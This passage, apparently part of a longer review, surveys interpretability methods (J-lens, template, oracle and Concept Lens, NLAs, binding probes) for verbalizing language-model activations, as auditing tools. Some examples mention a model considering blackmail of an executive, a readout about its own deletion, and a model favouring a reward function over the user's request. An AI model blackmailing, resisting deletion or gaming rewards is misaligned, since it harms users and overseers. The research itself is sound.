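Averaging over many prompts may matter less than this argument suggests. The J-lens beat the other lenses with as few as 10 prompts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind notes that even one prompt gives a respectable lens, in a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One prompt of 128 tokens contains about 8,000 pairs of an earlier and a later position, so it already provides a good deal of averaging.

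The tuned lens is fitted to match the model's final prediction, so it picks up anything in the activation that correlates with the answer and tends to show the answer too early. On one prompt, the model had to work out that a question was about Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward (layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth). The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58.

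Nanda explains that a regression like the tuned lens predicts what the model will eventually represent, given that it now represents basketball, while the Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to output if its representation of basketball were slightly stronger. Such a small change isn't enough to trigger further computation, so the result stays closer to what the activation contains now.

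To compare the lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, each a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens was best at finding these steps on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens on two-step questions was modest. It was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because a lens can read out the intermediate steps well without predicting the output well.

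### Splitting an activation into two parts

With no limit on how many to use, J-lens vectors can add up to more or less any activation, so Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few tokens at a time, and no negative weights:

$$h = \sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i + r,\qquad a_i\ge 0,\quad |S| = k$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token $i$, $S$ is a set of $k$ tokens, and $a_i$ is the amount of $v_i$ in the sum. Gradient pursuit, a search algorithm, looks for the tokens and amounts whose sum is closest to $h$. That sum is the J-space part of the activation, and $r$ is the remainder. The J-space is the set of activations that such a sum can match exactly.

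The same split works for any vector of the right size. The paper applies it to three kinds, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Vector | $k$ | Share of variance in the J-space part |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector: the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about" some concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts | 16 | median of 6–7% |
| Probe for the unspoken step in a two-step question | 25 | about 10–15% |
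| Ordinary activations | median number of active tokens at that layer, around 25 | at most 10%, beyond what random directions explain |

Variance here is squared length, so a share of 6.5% means the J-space part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is about 97% as long.

These shares depend on the rule as well as the model, since a larger $k$ would raise them. They also come partly from concepts that have ordinary names. The J-space part of a concept vector could well be even smaller when no token names the concept.

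The figure of 25 active tokens comes from adding J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improves the fit less than a random direction would. The median count is close to zero in the first third of the model, then levels off at about 25. These tokens don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only one or two of the words it had read ranked in the top 25 tokens at a single layer, and only about six did across all the layers studied. After it had read the first few names in a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 ranked in the top 25 at some layer, including ones it hadn't reached yet. The many animal tokens seem to represent the category together.

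For this reason, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, suspected that 25 was too high a count of ideas. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, point out that the count could also be too low, because it would miss any concept that no token names.

To find out what is in the remainder, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the features of a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions like the one Cywiński and colleagues used on Taboo models. Leaving out features that simply push the model to produce a particular next token, at most about 15% of the features lined up with a few J-lens vectors. Most of the others tracked syntax and bookkeeping. For example, one responded to the loop variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to section headings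 in academic papers.

These features are easy to describe in English from the texts on which they are active, as the paper does, but their J-lens readouts are unrelated to those descriptions. The 90% or more outside the J-space is therefore not an estimate of how much can't be described.

### Which part the model reports and reasons with

A small part of an activation can still be the part that matters. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another and see whether the model's answer follows. They take the J-lens vectors of a source token and a target token as the two columns of a matrix $V$, and compute

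$$c = V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

$V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each vector in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited activation contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same. After this edit, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8.

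The verbal report test prompts the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model has selected soccer, the edit might replace soccer with rugby. The replacement always starts outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap succeeds if it reaches the top five. The reasoning test uses 90 two-step questions like the one about spiders, and the swap succeeds only if the answer implied by the new concept ranks first.

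Gurnee and colleagues ran each test with plain J-lens vectors, then with the J-space part of a vector obtained without the lens, and then with only the remainder of that vector. They also tested the remainder with a clamp that holds the relevant token directions at their original values, so that later layers can't write the new concept into them.

| Test | J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder with clamp |
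|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step reasoning | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

All the edits in the report test were the same size, so the remainder's 5% isn't due to a smaller edit. However, some of the gap is expected from the method, because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the tokens the model produces, and a report consists of tokens.

The reasoning result is harder to dismiss because the model never outputs "spider". Swapping this intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has worked out the answer. The first swap might instead work because the vector for "spider" already contains some "8", but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

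The remainder's 28% shows that it also contains information about which concept is present. This effect nearly disappears with the clamp on, so later layers apparently convert the information into token directions before using it. The model therefore represents the concept in two forms and mostly uses the one tied to a word for reasoning.

Not every concept behaves like "spider". Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts that ask different things about one concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words, although doubling the strength of the edit often helped where the normal strength failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the swap may fail with number words because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because its working representation of a number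 does not line up with the token for it.

They also tested whether a model can report a concept injected into its activations, using a method from earlier work on introspection. They told the model that someone may have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" across the user's message, the model reported lightning without having used the word earlier in its answer. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as a pure J-lens vector, while the rest of the concept vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

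When the researchers in the same experiment injected nothing and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". That word was also near the top of the J-lens readout while the model was reading the prompt. So a self-report can match a real internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from. Every injected concept had a name, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could report an injected state that has no name.

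Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words matter so much to a model's reasoning because a language model can only act by producing tokens, so a format already close to tokens is convenient for many later steps. If so, a model that can also generate images might reason partly in visual terms, and checking whether it does would be a good test of the idea.

### The same information with and without its word

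Whether a piece of information is tied to a word can depend on how the model has to use it. Gurnee and colleagues show this by asking the model different questions about the same passage.

In one experiment, the passage is in Spanish, and the swap replaces "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens. In another, the passage's lines are roughly equal in length, and the swap changes every count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties.

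| Task | Relevant word in the J-lens readout | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | "Spanish" | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | "Spanish" | still writes in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | "Spanish" | still notices the French sentence |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | no numbers | breaks the line in the same place |
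| Give the length of the line | numbers at 20 positions | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | numbers at still more positions | F becomes S |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. "Spanish" appears about equally often in all four language tasks, so an auditor using only a lens couldn't tell which tasks depend on it. For line length, however, the numbers appear only when the task is to state the length or compute something from it. The model must represent the length in all three tasks, since it breaks its lines in the right place, but when it is only continuing the text, that representation isn't aligned with number tokens.

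The failed swaps are weaker evidence than they seem. When the readout contains no number, the number swap has little to change. The language swap edits only the question, so a model continuing the passage can still get the language from the passage. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model could also have used the passage when asked to name the language, but it answered "French".

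The results for grammar are similar. In one example, a passage breaks off where an adjective should come next. When asked for the next word, Sonnet 4.5 supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. "Past" likewise appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. The researchers found the same pattern with dialect, register, tone and grammatical number. In each case, the model's next word fitted the property, whether or not the property's name appeared.

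That still leaves the possibility that the property was in the J-space under some other word. To check, Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes for four properties, namely programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, and removed the J-space part of each probe. They then compared text that really had a property with text that the model was only told to imagine having it:

- A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.
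- An instruction to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python put "python" high in the readout, but hardly moved the probe for Python code.

The past-tense result is the paper's clearest evidence of a state that a probe can read but a token lens can't. Past tense is an ordinary property with a name. The activation isn't aligned with that name in this case, but asking one question is enough to introduce it.

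Much competent behavior doesn't seem to need representations that align with words. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero when they did this across the widest range of layers, and translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

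### Replications and objections

Like other lenses, the J-lens shows a concept such as "prompt injection" only in pieces, and extensions of the method are needed to show whole phrases. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognize. They also don't know whether the first third of the model contains nothing reportable or the lens can't read it.

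Butlin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even if a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with, there is no reason for that set to match the vocabulary exactly. It might contain one representation for a dog that does something and another for a dog that something happens to, while the vocabulary has "dog", "Dog" and "DOG". The J-space would then only approximate the set, and some of what the paper assigns to the remainder would belong in it. Gurnee and colleagues found a hint of this in some layers, where the model's next step amplified certain autoencoder features even more than it amplified the J-lens vectors.

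Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and considers the core claims replicated. The details are more mixed:

- Report swaps had a weak but positive effect.
- The tests on multilingual prompts and on prompts with typos worked.
- The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because Qwen is less capable.
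- On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

The two-step result matters most here because it is the opposite of what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy. If "France" and "Paris" lie close together in the model, it could reach the answer without a separate intermediate step.

The Qwen work also shows how much the J-space depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". On ambiguous text, such as a first line that might be prose or verse, these tokens appeared in the J-lens readout, often shortly before "song" or "poem". Pushing activations away from them made the model less likely to recognize a pun or keep up a rhyme, though removing them did little. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and suspects that models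 with mostly English vocabularies have similar states, which no single token would reveal. A state can therefore be token-aligned in one model and not in another, even if both use it the same way.

The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a clearer failure, in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, first with 30 sequences and then with 150. Predicting the output is a poor test of the J-lens, since it did worst at this in the original paper too. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on the task where, according to the theory behind it, it should do better. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have a J-space as rich as Claude's. For now, the precise percentages are best read as applying only to a few Claude models.

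### Can a verbalizer read the rest?

The remainder's 5% in the report test does not set a limit on verbalizers, because the swap experiments measure what the model's own later layers do with an activation. A verbalizer receives the whole vector, including the remainder, and training can teach it to use information that the model doesn't use for speech. The tense probe shows that such information can be read from an activation.

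The limit probably applies more to some verbalizers than to others. Patchscopes and *SelfIE* use the layers of an ordinary language model without further training, and those layers favor the J-space. In Claude, the small network in the next layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to these directions as to ordinary ones. An untrained verbalizer may therefore miss much of what the model itself can't report. The limit applies less to Activation Oracles and NLAs, because their training changes the layers that read the activations.

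A reconstructor can recover 60% to 80% of the variance in activations from NLA descriptions, far more than the J-space part contains. The descriptions might cover much of the remainder, or the reconstructor might be inferring it, and high reconstruction alone doesn't show which. For example, if a description mentions only that a passage is in Spanish, the reconstructor can fill in whatever usually accompanies Spanish text, including parts of the activation that the verbalizer never used.

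A more direct comparison comes from a test in which Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent either J-lens readouts or NLA descriptions. The agent had to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The two tools did about equally well on four transcripts, and the NLA did much better on the other two:

| Transcript | J-lens score out of 10 | NLA score out of 10 |
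|---|---|---|
| Claude gives an even number, which a reward function favors, when the user asked for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

In the Russian case, the NLA descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start of the message, before the first cultural clue, the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens at those positions. The NLA may have detected something that wasn't tied to a token, or the claim may be made up. The scores can't settle this, because the answers counted as correct came from the earlier NLA study.

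A better test would use the split the paper already provides. Researchers could give a verbalizer only the J-space part of an activation, then only the remainder, scaled to the same length, and ask about a property they can check, such as tense. Gurnee and colleagues report no such experiment. If a verbalizer could tell past from present using the remainder alone, that would be good evidence that it can read states that aren't tied to a word.

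## What happens when a concept needs more than one token?

Many models split the ordinary word "blackmail" into several tokens, starting with "black". The J-lens may therefore show only "black" for a state about blackmail, and also for a state about a black hole. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt asks for the boundary around an object with enough gravity to trap light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first represent a black hole, and the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

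Averaging the directions of a concept's tokens loses word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same average. The direction for "blackmail" also need not lie anywhere between those for "black" and "mail". Computing a J-lens vector for the whole word isn't straightforward, because the score of "mail" depends heavily on whether the model has just written "black". The calculation would have to include the model writing the first part of the word.

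A model may still have one direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example of numbers. Many models treat each digit as a separate token, but a model that reaches twenty-two partway through a calculation probably has a direction for twenty-two. The lens would then have no name for a concept that the model represents.

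### The template lens

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find such directions, the template lens. It starts from contexts in which the model is about to say a particular word:

1. Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word.
2. The model reads each passage, and the researchers average its activations at the last token. This gives a mean activation $\mu_w$ for the word $w$ at each layer.
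3. They subtract the mean over all the words, $\mu$, which leaves what is specific to this word. This step is called centring.
4. They multiply the result by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much activations vary in each direction. This step is called whitening.

The resulting direction, or template, is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable.

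A made-up example shows what whitening does. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and across passages the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. Passages that lead up to "blackmail" raise both by 3, which is an ordinary change for the first number but an unusual one for the second. Dividing each increase by its variance gives (0.33, 3), so the template relies almost entirely on the second number, which better distinguishes "blackmail" from other words.

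The template lens is also related to the J-lens. By Stein's lemma, if activations followed a bell curve, the template lens formula would give the average effect of a small change in the activation on the probability of the word. The J-lens measures roughly this effect for single tokens. Real activations don't follow a bell curve, so Gurnee and colleagues treat this connection only as a reason to expect the two lenses to behave similarly.

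On a transcript in which a model considers blackmailing an executive, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext" where the template lens showed "blackmail". Templates also work for swapping one concept for another. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed its answer to "German". Swapping the J-lens vector for "tch" with the one for "beeth" did not have this effect.

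Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of length using 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate step whose name was one to four tokens long. The J-lens often placed single-token steps in its top ten but did much worse on longer names, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps followed the same pattern over 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones. The two lenses performed about the same on single-token concepts.

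This is close to a test missing from the Taboo studies, which never compared secrets that have their own token with secrets that don't. If models represented concepts with longer names less clearly, the template lens should also have got worse as names got longer. But with only 126 prompts spread over four lengths, a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

The template lens also has faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate step. It also ranks a few words high on many transcripts where they seem irrelevant, and the researchers simply removed those words from the list.

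The bigger limitation is the list itself, because no list can include every phrase a model might represent. This one has about 12,700 words, and each word requires a few hundred passages. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release for the open model Qwen3.6 27B, has 13,174 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", and a larger version adds 557 phrases.

### The oracle lens

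The oracle lens, from the same appendix, trains two more models instead of using the list. Unlike an Activation Oracle, it doesn't answer questions.

Gong and colleagues train one of the two models, the reconstructor, to turn a phrase into a template vector. They train it on existing templates and then freeze it. The other model, the oracle, receives an activation and proposes a short list of phrases. It first learns from examples made by splitting activations into directions for known phrases. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for phrases whose vectors can together rebuild more of the activation.

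To read a new activation $h$, the oracle proposes phrases $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns each into a vector. A final fit then chooses the amount of each:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_K\ge 0}\ \Big\lVert h-\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i R(p_i)\Big\rVert^2$$

A phrase that doesn't help to rebuild the activation gets an amount near zero, and no phrase can get a negative amount.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, these sums explained an average of 31% of the variance after whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction counts equally. This figure isn't comparable to the J-space's share of at most 10%, which is of unwhitened variance.

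The phrases can be much more informative than single tokens. On the blackmail transcript, the oracle produced "blackmail him by revealing". On faulty code, just before the function returned, it produced both "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug, and the start of the error message the bug would cause.

At most positions, the phrases looked like predictions of upcoming text. At periods, line breaks and similar boundaries, they often looked like comments on the situation. For example, at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from that position, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The oracle is rewarded the same way at every position, so Gurnee and colleagues attribute this difference to the activations. However, the reconstructor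 learned from phrases in the assistant's replies, and this may make comments in the assistant's voice more likely.

An NLA trains its verbalizer and reconstructor together, so the reconstructor can adapt to made-up details that happen to be useful. The oracle lens uses a frozen reconstructor, which can't adapt this way, so Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less. They don't test this. The oracle lens also recovers considerably less of the activation than an NLA does.

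Public versions for Qwen3.6 27B suggest that the main difficulty is finding the right phrases. The model card *Oracle Lens* reports that its oracles' phrases explained 15% to 19% of the variance, compared with a ceiling of 48% for the examples they were trained to imitate. In a related release, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, reinforcement learning raised the variance explained from 12% to 15.5%.

### Concept Lens

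Gong and colleagues' two-step method, Concept Lens, takes the fragment from a token lens as a clue. It uses neither a fixed list nor a trained oracle.

Concept Lens first generates candidate concepts. It takes tokens from the top 100 of a token lens, such as "black", and adds each one after the original prompt and a request to name the concept the model will think of. The model then completes the name, which might give "black hole" or "black coffee". Concept Lens keeps up to 25 candidates at each layer. When the researchers supplied the correct first token, the model completed the right concept in 89.9% of cases.

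The second step scores each candidate by how closely its direction matches the activation under study, and ranks it against every token in the vocabulary. To get a direction for "black hole", Concept Lens gives the model a fixed prompt containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. It takes the activations from that unrelated statement, subtracts their usual values, and averages the differences. Since only the concept changes between prompts, the resulting direction should mainly reflect the concept.

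To check the directions, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens and forced the model to read each as two, such as "airport" as "air" and "port". They compared the resulting direction with the J-lens vectors of all 500 whole words. The closest vector belonged to the right word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. Averaging the directions of the two fragments gave the right word only 23% to 67% of the time. So a model can combine fragments into much the same direction it uses for the whole word.

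The main benchmark has 2,400 clozes, which are fill-in-the-blank sentences like the one about gravity and light. Each describes a concept without naming it, and the model has to fill in a fact about that concept. The concepts' names are two to four tokens long, and about 37% are single words like "blackmail". The clozes come in pairs that test the same kind of fact about different concepts. Gong and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

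Concept Lens was run with both the J-lens and the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens from *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026). The J-lens works backward through the layers, and errors probably build up, which makes early layers hard to read. The R-lens limits this buildup by changing some rules of the backward calculation, for example by treating the factor that rescales each activation as a constant. On a prompt about the athlete Michael Jordan, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens only at layer 20.

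The table gives averages over the five models. A concept counts as found if it ranks in the top ten at any layer in a range of 26 to 52 layers that the researchers fixed beforehand. This rule is generous, but a random ranking would meet it less than 0.1% of the time.

| Method | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept in the top ten | In the top ten if researchers supply the right candidate |
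|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The main difficulty is finding candidates. When researchers supplied the right candidate, J-lens scoring succeeded in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model. The template lens did poorly mostly because its list of 38,400 concepts contained only a quarter of the answers. When the answer was on the list, the lens ranked it in the top ten 77% to 91% of the time.

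The last column also makes the template lens look worse than it is. Its target competed with all 38,400 concepts on the list as well as the vocabulary, while a target in Concept Lens competed with the vocabulary and at most 25 other candidates.

The comparison with the oracle lens doesn't show which method is better, because all three success rates were close to zero. Gong and colleagues tested a public version of the oracle lens for Qwen3.6 27B that reads a single layer. They allowed each method ten outputs and counted a success if any output contained the concept's name. The oracle lens succeeded on 2.17% of clozes, Concept Lens with the R-lens on 2.79%, and Concept Lens with the J-lens on 1.08%. The rates are probably this low because the tested layer comes just before the ones where first tokens become readable in this model.

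The methods differ more clearly in the time and money they take to prepare. For Qwen3.6 27B, preparing Concept Lens takes at most 0.1 hours on an A100 chip once a J-lens exists. The template lens takes 20 to 30 hours, plus at least $1,500 to have the passages written. Gong and colleagues estimate that an oracle lens that reads one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours.

### How much comes from the prompt?

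Concept Lens uses the text of the prompt to propose candidates, so it risks text inversion. A description of an object that traps light is enough to guess "black hole" without looking at activations. Gong and colleagues tested this by having the model propose concepts from the prompt alone, with no first token from a lens. With R-lens scoring, the average success rate fell only from 54.5% to 47.2%, and on Qwen3.6 27B it rose from 40.3% to 52.8%. On four of the five models, the prompt alone produced the right candidate more often than the J-lens clues did. Much of the success in finding candidates therefore comes from the text.

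The scoring step depends on the activation. In one control, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their directions fixed but replaced the activation with one from the paired cloze. The share of targets ranked in the top ten candidates fell from 61–88% to 1–11%.

But scoring candidates against the activation may not add much to what can be inferred from the prompt. Gong and colleagues also ranked candidates by how likely the model was to write them after the prompt. On clozes where the right concept was among the candidates, this ranking put the concept in the top ten 80% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the activation score. The gap was two to four percentage points on the three largest models, and the activation score had the advantage of counting the best of many layers.

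Swaps are better evidence because the prompt stays the same. Gong and colleagues replaced the direction for a cloze's concept with the direction for its partner's concept. The partner's answer then reached the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with at most 5% for random directions. So the model uses these directions, or something close to them, to work out its answers.

Swaps with the template lens did much worse here, at 7% to 28%, although Gurnee and colleagues found that they worked well for long names. The cause is unclear because the models and editing procedures differ.

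The clozes also don't guarantee that a model forms the concept. When Gong and colleagues reworded 1,518 of them and asked for only the answer, Concept Lens with the J-lens found at most 4% of the concepts in Qwen3-14B, compared with 31.5% on the full benchmark. They suggest that the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept under the new wording. The readout could also be failing, and we can't tell which from the success rate.

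### Concepts with a short name and states without one

When a lens returns only "phot", the missing token may reflect a limit of the readout rather than the representation. The model may still represent photosynthesis as a whole, in a direction that researchers can find with a template and edit with a swap.

This is encouraging for verbalizers that write free text. But neither group tested an Activation Oracle or an NLA, so it is unknown whether these recover multi-token concepts as well as single-token ones.

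All of the benchmark's targets also have short, conventional names, of four words at most. They include people, places, organizations and diseases. The name serves as the topic of the passages for the template lens and goes into the fixed prompt for Concept Lens. Gong and colleagues do show readouts for a contradiction and for irony, but these are single examples, and both concepts have ordinary names.

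*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tested a public oracle lens on faulty computer programs, and its results suggest what can go wrong without such a name. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B short programs and read one activation at the end of each. They chose bugs that the model rarely or never mentioned unprompted, though it could predict their results and explain them when asked. When a program let a product's stock fall below zero, nine of ten readouts gave a negative result. When a program reported a battery at 104%, no readout gave a number over 100, and when another charged a shipping fee to exactly the wrong customers, no readout mentioned the error. No readout for any program explained why the result was wrong.

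## Can a verbalizer report how concepts are related?

"Anna supervises Ben" and "Ben supervises Anna" contain the same three concepts, so a list with *Anna*, *Ben* and *supervise* at the top fits both. The sentences differ in binding, that is, in who fills which role. Binding can matter a lot to an auditor. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model.

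According to Dawlah and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens gives an unstructured set of concepts, and leave open whether the J-space binds those concepts to roles. A verbalizer can express roles in a sentence, but it first has to find them in the activations.

### Matching tags

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model marks things that belong together with matching tags. Take the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." On their account, the activations at the names and countries are roughly

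$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0),\qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f(\text{Laos}) + b_A(0)$$

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1),\qquad Z_{\text{Peru}} = f(\text{Peru}) + b_A(1)$$

Here $f$ is the content and $b$ is the tag, which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The model identifies Alice's country by finding the one whose tag matches hers. If researchers swap Alice's and Bob's tags without changing the content, the model outputs Peru as Alice's country.

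Later work suggests that the tags mostly encode order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction for an entity's place in the sequence, and moving an activation along it changed which attribute the model retrieved. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studied texts with several relations and found two directions that form a grid and seem to encode the entity's number and the relation's number. Moving an activation into another cell changes the answer to that cell's attribute.

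This is a problem for a verbalizer that reads one activation at a time, because a tag doesn't name the other concept in the pair. The activation at "Laos" could contain the country and the tag "first pair" without containing Alice. An NLA could then correctly write "Laos" but have no basis for saying who lives there. An Activation Oracle that received the activations at both "Alice" and "Laos" could in principle match their tags.

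A verbalizer could read all the pairs from a single activation if the model collected them at the end of the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested for this with texts that change the contents of several boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, its probes did not find the full state of the boxes in the final token's activation.

### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a method that reads the tags. It works in three steps:

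1. Four probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, go through the tokens. At each token, a probe either picks a value, such as "Laos", or reports that there is none.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the method finds the name with the best-matching tag. It compares activations only along 50 directions, out of 5,120, that carry binding information.
3. It writes each match as a proposition, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

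To find the 50 directions, the researchers moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, so the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then looked for small changes to a name and a country that together restored the right answer.

They fitted the probes to Tulu 2 13B, an open model, using texts made of simple template sentences about two people, with six facts in each text. The table gives the share of texts for which each method got all six facts right and added no wrong ones.

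| Text | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |

The probes did better on a more lenient measure, the overlap between the propositions they produced and the true ones, which was 0.90 for short stories. With random directions in place of the binding directions, the overlap on template sentences fell to 0.33. A method that found all the right words but paired them by coin toss would score about the same. It would typically get three of the six facts right and produce three wrong ones, so three of the nine distinct propositions would be in both sets.

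The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave a fully correct set for only 7% of template texts, but the probes still gave one for 98%. So activations can contain correct bindings that the model's output contradicts, and people want verbalizers to report this kind of information.

However, the method infers "lives in" from the type of attribute, since every country in these texts is where somebody lives. The probes don't read the relation itself. This inference wouldn't work for "Anna supervises Ben", where both words are names and the method would have to tell which name has which role. Feng and colleagues leave roles to future work. They also found that their similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third in a text about three people.

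### The same attribute in two formats

An attribute found in an activation may belong to someone other than the character under discussion. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying a trait such as "brave" or "calm". Probes on the activations at the periods could decode the current character's trait almost perfectly, and often the previous character's trait too.

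The model represents the current character's trait and the previous character's trait in different formats, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The probe weights for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11.

The model also uses the two copies of a trait differently. In lists containing sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool," the researchers replaced activations with those from a prompt where Alice had a different trait. Replacing them at Alice's tokens changed the model's answer about whether anyone in the list was tall, but replacing them at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. The copy at Bob's tokens did affect the answer when the question was about two neighbors, such as who came after Alice or whether adjacent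 characters had opposite traits.

A verbalizer that reads Bob's tokens could therefore detect "tall" and wrongly attribute it to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that automatic labels for autoencoder features could be wrong in a similar way. Patchscopes might instead miss Alice's trait altogether, because it relies on the layers of an ordinary model, which seem not to use the prior-entity copy when answering simple factual questions. A trained verbalizer could learn to distinguish the formats, but only if its training rewarded this.

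Some errors may come from the model being read, since a verbalizer can't recover a binding that the model never formed. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to attach two bindings to one word. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at recalling who did what, and several much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded.

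### Relations as linear maps

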